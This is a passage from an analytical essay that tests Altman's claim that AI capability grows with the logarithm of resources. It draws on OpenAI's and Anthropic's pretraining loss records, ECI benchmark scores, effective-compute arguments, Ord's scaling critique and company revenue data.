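Before Altman made his claim, several well-known researchers had already predicted that scaling would run into limits. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that bigger models would not make deep learning reliable, and in November 2024 he said that language models had reached diminishing returns. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Scaling Myths* (2024) that scaling laws predict loss rather than useful abilities, and that scale alone would almost certainly not lead to AGI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who had done as much as anyone to promote scaling, told Reuters in November 2024 that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later he told a conference that pretraining as the field knew it would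 end, because there is only one internet to train on.

These forecasts mix doubt that progress would continue with doubt that scale alone could sustain it, and one doubt has proved much more justified than the other.

AI models have kept improving since Altman wrote. At the time, the best model on the ECI, the index that combines many benchmarks, was OpenAI's o1, with a score of 143. By September 2026 OpenAI's best model had reached 166 and Anthropic's 164, according to Epoch AI. That is a gain of 23 points in the 21 months after o1's release, compared with 16 points in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1. Epoch AI looked for this speed-up in four measures and found it in three. On the fourth, an index built from a coding benchmark that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, progress continued at its old pace.

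The doubt about scale alone has held up much better. Epoch AI calculates that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Reasoning models came from a change in method. Developers used more reinforcement learning to teach models to work through a problem at length before answering. But this method also uses a great deal of compute, both in training and in answering, and Altman's "resources" include that compute. Sutskever thought that scaling had run its course in pretraining specifically. Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence on whether it had, because the leading companies kept their training losses secret.

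### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, lists the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own codebase. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wanted developers to agree on shared safety limits based partly on loss. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

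METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and one year at the later rate.

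Progress was less even than the earlier line shows. GPT-4 came out only months after GPT-3.5, but the loss fell by 0.08 between them, more than the line gives for the whole period from late 2022 to early 2026. After GPT-4 the loss barely changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes how little separates GPT-4 from GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Sutskever's account of a plateau therefore describes pretraining at OpenAI in those years fairly well, but it failed as a forecast in 2026. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the record as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory that pretraining is still improving.

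Raschka also asks for OpenAI's chart, which plots loss against release date, to be redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that version, nobody can use the record to confirm Altman's formula. A steeper line over time could mean that compute grew faster, that methods improved faster, or that each tenfold increase in compute began to produce a larger improvement. Only the last would change the shape of the curve Altman described.

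OpenAI's version numbers can serve as a crude substitute for compute figures, since each half number stands for a tenfold increase. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by only 0.03 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which looks like shrinking returns. On the ECI, scores rose by about 13 and then 11 points over the same two steps, which looks a lot like logarithmic growth. I wouldn't put much weight on either pattern, since a naming convention is a poor measure of compute and GPT-4.5 also benefited from two more years of research.

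### Why did the loss fall faster in 2026?

The most mundane explanation for the bend in METR's chart is that OpenAI finally scaled up pretraining. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that the bend coincides with a model known internally as Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw adds that OpenAI was widely understood to have failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply the accumulated research and use computers it already had. gw considers this the hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it.

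The size of the effect is at least plausible. Two missed years of compute growth, at four to five times a year, would multiply compute by about 20, or 1.3 tenfold steps. If each tenfold step lowers the loss by 0.08, as it seemed to for GPT-4, the backlog would account for 0.10 of the roughly 0.14 fall since GPT-5.2. At GPT-4.5's rate, it would account for less than 0.05. Accumulated research would have to account for the rest. If this explanation is right, the steep line should flatten once the backlog is used up.

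Another possibility is that algorithmic progress sped up, perhaps because AI now helps with the research. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese press report, gives some of OpenAI's evidence. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. One researcher on GPT-6.2 Astra said a key insight came from discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This makes an acceleration believable, but much of the bend came before October, and a higher completion rate doesn't show how many of the pretraining gains would have happened without AI's help.

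Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. The test text is also code, so if newer models train on more code, they will predict it better without having improved as much at everything else. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Ivanov measured the losses of openly available models on code, web text and miscellaneous material, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, so the choice of code probably matters little, at least for those models.

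OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary packs more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse than it was, and the tokenizer change would explain part of the flat stretch after GPT-4. That could exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but it wouldn't produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

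The delayed scale-up seems to me the simplest of the three explanations, because it would produce both the long flat stretch and the sudden drop. It is also compatible with a large contribution from better methods. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing the compute used for each point.

### The same loss, very different scores

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) added Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable, not their levels. Kaplan praised loss as a research tool but stressed that it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

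His comparison of OpenAI's models shows how much that matters. In the table below, the losses and Anthropic's capability scores come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an AI-written Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. The last column gives Epoch AI's separately published scores, which agree with Anthropic's to within about two points.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index | Epoch AI's ECI |
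|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it. The pattern is similar but smaller among Anthropic's own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.5, from April 2026, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI scores it 21 points higher.

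OpenAI still had to use compute for reinforcement learning to produce o3's advantage, and o3 uses more compute than GPT-4o on each answer. If Altman's R includes both, o3 may well have had more of the resources that mattered than GPT-4o did. GPT-4.5 is harder to reconcile with the formula. It is a very large model, yet a smaller one trained differently outperformed it, so how a developer uses compute can matter more than how much it uses.

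Ivanov estimated the part of progress that loss does not measure. He took 19 openly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models whose base models had equal loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The frontier for openly available reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress came from something other than a better base model. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models, and his formula cannot separate the effect of better reinforcement learning methods from that of bigger reinforcement learning budgets.

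The same ambiguity affects a speed-up at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been gaining capability at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, as 虎嗅网 reports. METR's researchers thought AI help with research was a likely cause but did not rule out others. The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. If AI assistance were the main cause, it would be odd for Anthropic's jump to look so much like OpenAI's, which happened before coding agents were much use. Both companies may simply have started to spend heavily on a stage of training they had neglected, which would speed up progress only once.

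### How much did better methods contribute?

Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He adds that outside estimates have usually been too high.

That ceiling is low, because Meta had used 3.8×10^25 operations for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. A Claude model trained with 10^26 would have used only 2.6 times as much. Epoch AI scores that Llama model at 129, and the lowest score it lists for any Claude model released in the first seven months of 2026 is 152, for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

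Training compute accounts for about 4 of those 23 points, judging by the LLaMA families that Ho and colleagues used to estimate its effect. When their scale is converted using the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 or 10 ECI points, so a 2.6-fold increase adds about 4. The other 19 or so must have come from better methods and data, or from the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer. The exact split is uncertain, because Kaplan does not give a figure for each model and the companies may count operations differently. Still, even if the estimated gain per tenfold increase is far off, training compute would leave most of the 23 points unexplained.

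Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress makes training about six times as efficient each year. In Altman's formula, this adds 0.78b a year, while growth in actual compute adds 0.6b to 0.7b. On these figures, better methods have contributed slightly more than half of the annual gain. In ECI points, compute adds about 6 or 7 a year and better methods add 7 or 8, for a total close to the 14 that Epoch AI observes. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ho and colleagues inferred the efficiency gains from much the same kind of benchmark scores.

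Patel and Han (September 2026) investigated where such gains come from in a small-scale training experiment. They found a 12.0-fold gain in efficiency from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from changes to the model. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined effect. This gives Altman a partial defence, because he listed data among the resources. But a developer who filters and rewrites text so that a model learns more from each page has not necessarily used more data. The improvement comes from knowing which text to use, which is closer to a method than to a quantity one could put into a logarithm.

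### Does "effective compute" rescue the formula?

A defender of Altman can reply that "resources" should mean effective compute: the actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If C is compute and A is efficiency relative to some starting year, the formula becomes

I = a + b·log10(C × A) = a + b·log10(C) + b·log10(A)

A Claude model trained with 10^26 operations in 2026 then counts as having used far more resources than a 2024 model trained with the same number of operations. Progress can therefore be faster than spending alone would predict and still be logarithmic in resources counted this way.

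To measure A, researchers calculate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match a new model's performance, then divide by the compute the new model actually used. So A is derived from the performance that the formula is supposed to explain. If a model performs better than expected, the calculation gives a higher A, and the formula still fits. Researchers can still test whether the curve for a fixed set of methods is logarithmic, but they can't test the formula from a record of successive models with different methods alone.

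Effective compute also makes the formula much less useful for prediction. Suppose a developer expects its actual compute to grow 20-fold over two years, which adds 1.3b. The total gain is 2.3b if efficiency improves threefold a year, 2.9b if it improves sixfold, and 3.3b if it improves tenfold. Davidson (2026) mentions the tenfold rate as a rumour in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* The developer can plan the 20-fold increase by ordering chips, but the rest of the gain depends on discoveries, which the scaling laws don't predict. Altman's "continuous and predictable gains" held when compute was added to a known method, but the gains since he wrote have depended heavily on methods that nobody had yet tried at scale.

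But research also uses compute. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers have to train many trial models to find out which ideas work. If so, developers buy part of A indirectly with C, and resources deserve more credit than the split above gives them. I think this correctly describes what drives the industry, but it doesn't fully justify Altman's claim, which refers to the resources used to train and run a particular model. Those resources don't include the cost of years of experiments, most of which fail. A rival that learns the successful method from a published paper will also get a better model from the same training budget, without paying for the experiments.

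Some methods also give large gains only at large scale, so C and A are not independent. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher who measures the gain at the larger scale will credit the design with all of it, although most of it depends on the extra compute.

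Davidson proposes a way to separate the two. Say a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3×10^25 in 2026, using new methods. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, the usual calculation gives an efficiency gain of about 3.3. Under Davidson's proposal, the company would also use the new methods to train a model with only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5×10^25 to match that one, the gain without any extra compute is only 2.5. Davidson guesses that the correction is small in practice, because companies probably remeasure efficiency every few months and their training runs don't grow much in between. The companies have not published the figures that would check this guess. Small experiments such as Patel and Han's have the opposite problem, because a change to the model that gives a 3.7-fold gain at small scale may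 give a considerably larger or smaller gain in a run the size of a leading laboratory's.

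## Is a logarithmic return a bad bargain, and are the steps equal?

Under Altman's formula, each further step in intelligence takes ten times the resources of the last, yet he saw no reason for investment to slow. Four weeks before Altman's essay, Toby Ord called the same kind of curve evidence of "poor but predictable scaling" in *The Scaling Paradox*, which Forethought published. Ord's essay is still the clearest case that logarithmic returns are bad news.

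### Ord's case

Ord starts from OpenAI's charts for o1, where exam accuracy rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so the compute required rises exponentially with accuracy. Computer scientists usually take an exponential increase in resources for linear gains as a sign that a problem is intractable, or at least that the method is close to brute force. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before. Ord remarks that in any other area of life, people would hope for a perceptible improvement from 70 times the resources. On this view, better algorithms don't help much, because they divide the compute required by a constant without changing its exponential growth rate.

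Ord gets a more striking number from Kaplan's 2020 law, in which loss falls as the 1/20th power of compute. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the compute needed rises as the 20th power of accuracy. Cutting the loss from 6 to 3 doubles the accuracy and takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. A 20th power grows more slowly than an exponential, but Ord notes that tractable problems rarely involve powers above 3.

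The figure of a million depends on measuring loss from zero, which no model can reach. Hoffmann's law has a floor, and halving the part of the loss above that floor takes roughly a hundred times the compute. Ord reads the bend in Hoffmann's curve as a sign of even worse scaling, which is correct for someone aiming at zero loss. The comparison with intractable problems has a similar weakness. In those problems, the computation needed grows exponentially with a countable size, such as the number of cities on a salesman's route, and a percentage on a mathematics exam isn't a size in that sense.

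A hundredfold increase is still expensive, but Ord doesn't conclude that developers are wasting their money. The early believers in scaling saw that a large company could afford thousands of times more compute than anyone had used, and that the result might still be worth the price. At the high end, AI might replace more than half of all human labour. Ord also points out that financial returns may rise quickly with technical quality. If they rise fast enough to outpace the cost, each extra dollar earns more than the one before, and a few companies will each invest as much as they can. Profits from one model can then pay for the next until power, chips or data run out. Ord's criticism is about technical progress per dollar, so it is compatible with Altman's conclusion about investment.

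### Do small developers catch up?

Diminishing returns could also make the bargain a bad one by making a lead impossible to keep. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a leading developer, whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one that spends $1,000 every year. For both, the effective compute a dollar buys grows 1.4-fold a year from cheaper hardware and 2.8-fold from better algorithms. Both also follow a version of Hoffmann's law in which the loss above the floor is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.155.

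At first the leader pulls ahead. Then its loss nears the floor and has little further to fall, while the meek developer keeps improving through shared progress alone. With those numbers, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years the gap is down to 0.09, although the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With one close to Kaplan's, the gap peaks after about ten years.

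This argument depends on loss having a floor. Under Altman's formula, the leader's advantage would widen by 0.55b every year for as long as its spending kept growing at that rate. It would also widen steadily if ability were measured as −log10(L − E), the scale on which Altman's formula is exact, even though the same losses show the meek developer catching up. Whether the meek developer catches up in ability therefore depends on whether a small difference in loss near the floor is a small difference in ability.

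Gundlach and colleagues assume that a logarithmic return is usually a bad bargain, but they acknowledge where this might fail. Their model describes prediction of a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what a model learns, and may take it well beyond imitating people. A large gain in skill can also produce only a tiny improvement in average loss. For example, a model must learn the rules of arithmetic to predict the few words in ordinary text that require it. In contests such as running races, a slight edge can decide who wins nearly every time. The strongest objection to the assumption is that GPT-4o and o3 had almost equal pretraining losses, although o3 was far more capable.

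The available market data are mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had closed much of the gap with the best models on MMLU-Pro. But when they used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing, a result they called inconclusive. Cheap access to a good model is easier to explain than cheap training, since someone else has already paid to train it. The theory also favors the meek developer by assuming free access to every new algorithm, though leading companies keep many of their methods secret.

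### The third observation as a formula

Altman's answer to all this is that small gains in intelligence are worth a great deal. Write the first observation with a natural logarithm and drop the constant:

I = b·ln(R)

Here b is the gain from multiplying resources by about 2.7 instead of by ten. Now suppose value, V, grows exponentially with intelligence:

V = e^(cI) = e^(bc·ln(R)) = R^(bc)

The exponential cancels the logarithm, so value grows as a power of resources, with exponent bc. If bc is 0.5, ten times the resources bring 3.2 times the value. If it is 1, they bring ten times the value, and if it is 1.5, 32 times. Each extra dollar adds more value than the last only when bc exceeds 1.

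A product below 1 can still be a good bargain for a while. If a developer's models are worth 20√R billion dollars when it spends R billion, spending $100 billion brings in $200 billion. Beyond that point each extra dollar brings in less than a dollar, and at $400 billion the developer only breaks even. So exponential value alone isn't enough to support Altman's conclusion that exponentially growing investment has no reason to stop.

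But Altman claimed that value is super-exponential, meaning it eventually outgrows e^(cI) for every fixed c. One example is V = e^(cI²), which equals R^(cb²·ln(R)). The exponent rises with R, so at some budget it must pass 1. Altman doesn't say how fast value grows, so that budget could be a million dollars or more money than exists. The pattern can't continue forever, because customers can't pay a developer more than the world produces.

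Altman gave no evidence for the third observation in *Three Observations*. His second observation makes the bargain worse for the developer, because if prices fall tenfold in a year, a model needs ten times the use to keep its revenue. Society may gain a great deal from the lower prices while the company that paid for the training gets very little of that gain.

### What revenue can tell us

*A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's chief financial officer, gives some evidence on revenue and compute. The company's compute, measured by the electrical power of its data centres, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion.

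Anthropic disclosed its costs when it filed to sell shares to the public. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The ratio worsened in the third quarter, when compute cost about $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, as Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026) reports. Dividing the logarithm of the growth in revenue by the logarithm of the growth in compute gives a rough exponent to set beside bc:

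| Company and period | Revenue grew by a factor of | Compute grew by a factor of | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | 10 | 9.5 (power) | 1.0 |
| Anthropic, second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026 | 14.7 | 4.0 (spending) | 1.9 |
| Anthropic, third quarter 2025 to third quarter 2026 | 12.3 | 4.8 (spending) | 1.6 |
| Anthropic, second to third quarter 2026 | 1.5 | 1.8 (spending) | 0.7 |

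Anthropic's yearly figures don't measure bc, although they appear to strongly support the third observation. Methods improved over the same period, so customers were paying partly for progress that didn't come from more compute. New products such as Claude Code also brought in customers. And much of any AI company's compute serves existing users, which doesn't make its models more intelligent. A hotel chain with ten times the rooms may well take in ten times the money without its rooms being any better. Serving more users could by itself explain OpenAI's exponent of 1.0, especially since Friar describes a company short of capacity.

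The same caution applies to the low figure in the last row. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to buy compute on short-term contracts at much higher prices, so its spending rose faster than the compute it received. Price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the two quarters.

Anthropic is betting heavily that returns will hold up. *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026) reports that the company has committed about $895 billion to computing and infrastructure, half of it due before the end of 2030. In *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) estimates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup such commitments. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Williams thinks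 continued exponential growth would easily cover the commitments, but that demand for Anthropic's products may be nearing saturation.

### Are the steps equal?

The phrase "linearly increasing intelligence" assumes a scale with equal steps. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that no one has justified that assumption. The objection rests on a 1997 paper by the psychologist Joel Michell and doesn't require a definition of intelligence. Michell argued that the amounts of a quantity must have an order and must also add up, as two lengths laid end to end make a longer length. He complained that psychologists had built instruments that assign numbers to minds without first finding out whether what they were measuring had this structure.

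IQ is Brock's main example. An IQ score tells you how far a person stands from the average of a reference group. The scale has no zero, so someone who scores 140 doesn't have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70. The Mohs hardness scale, which ranks minerals by which scratches which, shows how a ranking can mislead. It puts topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum. If you plotted Mohs numbers against some other property, the shape of the curve would depend as much on the numbering as on the minerals.

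Defining intelligence by money would at least give it a unit. Brock notes that OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits, and objects that a translator doesn't become less intelligent when machine translation lowers translators' pay. The definition would also ruin Altman's argument, because if intelligence is economic value, then value rises in exact proportion to intelligence and can't be super-exponential.

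A long-standing reply is that scores on different tests are correlated. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and inferred a common factor. AI models show the same pattern. Ho and colleagues found that a single capability number for each model explained, on average, 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. There are exceptions, such as Claude models, which did better than their capability number predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Still, the correlation is good evidence that "more capable" has a meaning that applies across tests.

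Agreement between tests doesn't show that the steps are equal, because tests can agree on which model is ahead without agreeing by how much. The ECI does more than rank models, since its S-curve also fixes the spacing between them. But even if the curve fit perfectly, the choice of scale would remain open. In the ECI's equation, a model's odds of success on a benchmark are e^(α(C − D)), where C is capability and D is difficulty. This equals (e^C/e^D)^α, so a researcher could call e^C the model's ability and e^D the benchmark's difficulty without changing any predicted score.

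### From capability to hours

A better reply is to measure models in hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task, by the time a skilled person needs, that it completes at a set success rate. Hours have a true zero and they add up, which is what Michell asked for. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with time horizons from METR and fitted

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The fit explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The best models were gaining an estimated 0.55 units of capability a year, which corresponds to tasks 7.6 times as long each year. This progress is a straight line on a chart of C and an exponential curve on a chart of hours.

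The same conversion works for compute. Putting k·ln(F) + c, the team's formula for the effect of training compute, in place of C gives

time horizon = constant × F^(3.69k)

For LLaMA and LLaMA 2, k was 0.18 and 0.20, so the exponent is 0.66 to 0.74. A tenfold increase in compute then multiplies task length by about 4.6 to 5.5, or by only 2.8 with the doubtful figure from LLaMA 3.1. For the same models and compute, C grows with the logarithm of compute, while task length in hours grows as a power of compute.

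This calculation combines two fits, so it includes the errors in both. The estimates of k come from models that were old and weak by late 2026, and nobody has shown that they hold for models trained mainly to reason. If the estimates do hold, and a model's value is proportional to the length of task it can do, then bc equals 3.69k, or about 0.7, and extra training compute brings diminishing returns. For returns to increase, value would have to rise faster than roughly the 1.4th or 1.5th power of task length. That is possible, since a model that can finish a month's project alone may be worth far more than one that needs a person to restart it every hour.

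However, hours measure the length of a task and don't define intelligence, since a ten-hour task may be ten easy pieces or one hard problem. Someone who thinks each doubling of task length takes the same amount of extra intelligence will prefer C, and someone who thinks each added hour takes the same amount will prefer the time horizon.

Testing Altman's first and third observations separately therefore requires an independent scale of intelligence. Suppose he is right that intelligence is I = b·ln(R), where R is resources, and that value is V = e^(cI). A critic could instead define intelligence as J = e^(cI), and say that it grows as a power of resources and that value is proportional to it. Altman and the critic would still predict the same value for any given amount of resources.

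A developer could test how value depends on resources, because the exponent bc involves no measure of intelligence. The developer would need to train several models with the same methods but different amounts of compute, offer them to the same customers, and record what they were willing to pay.
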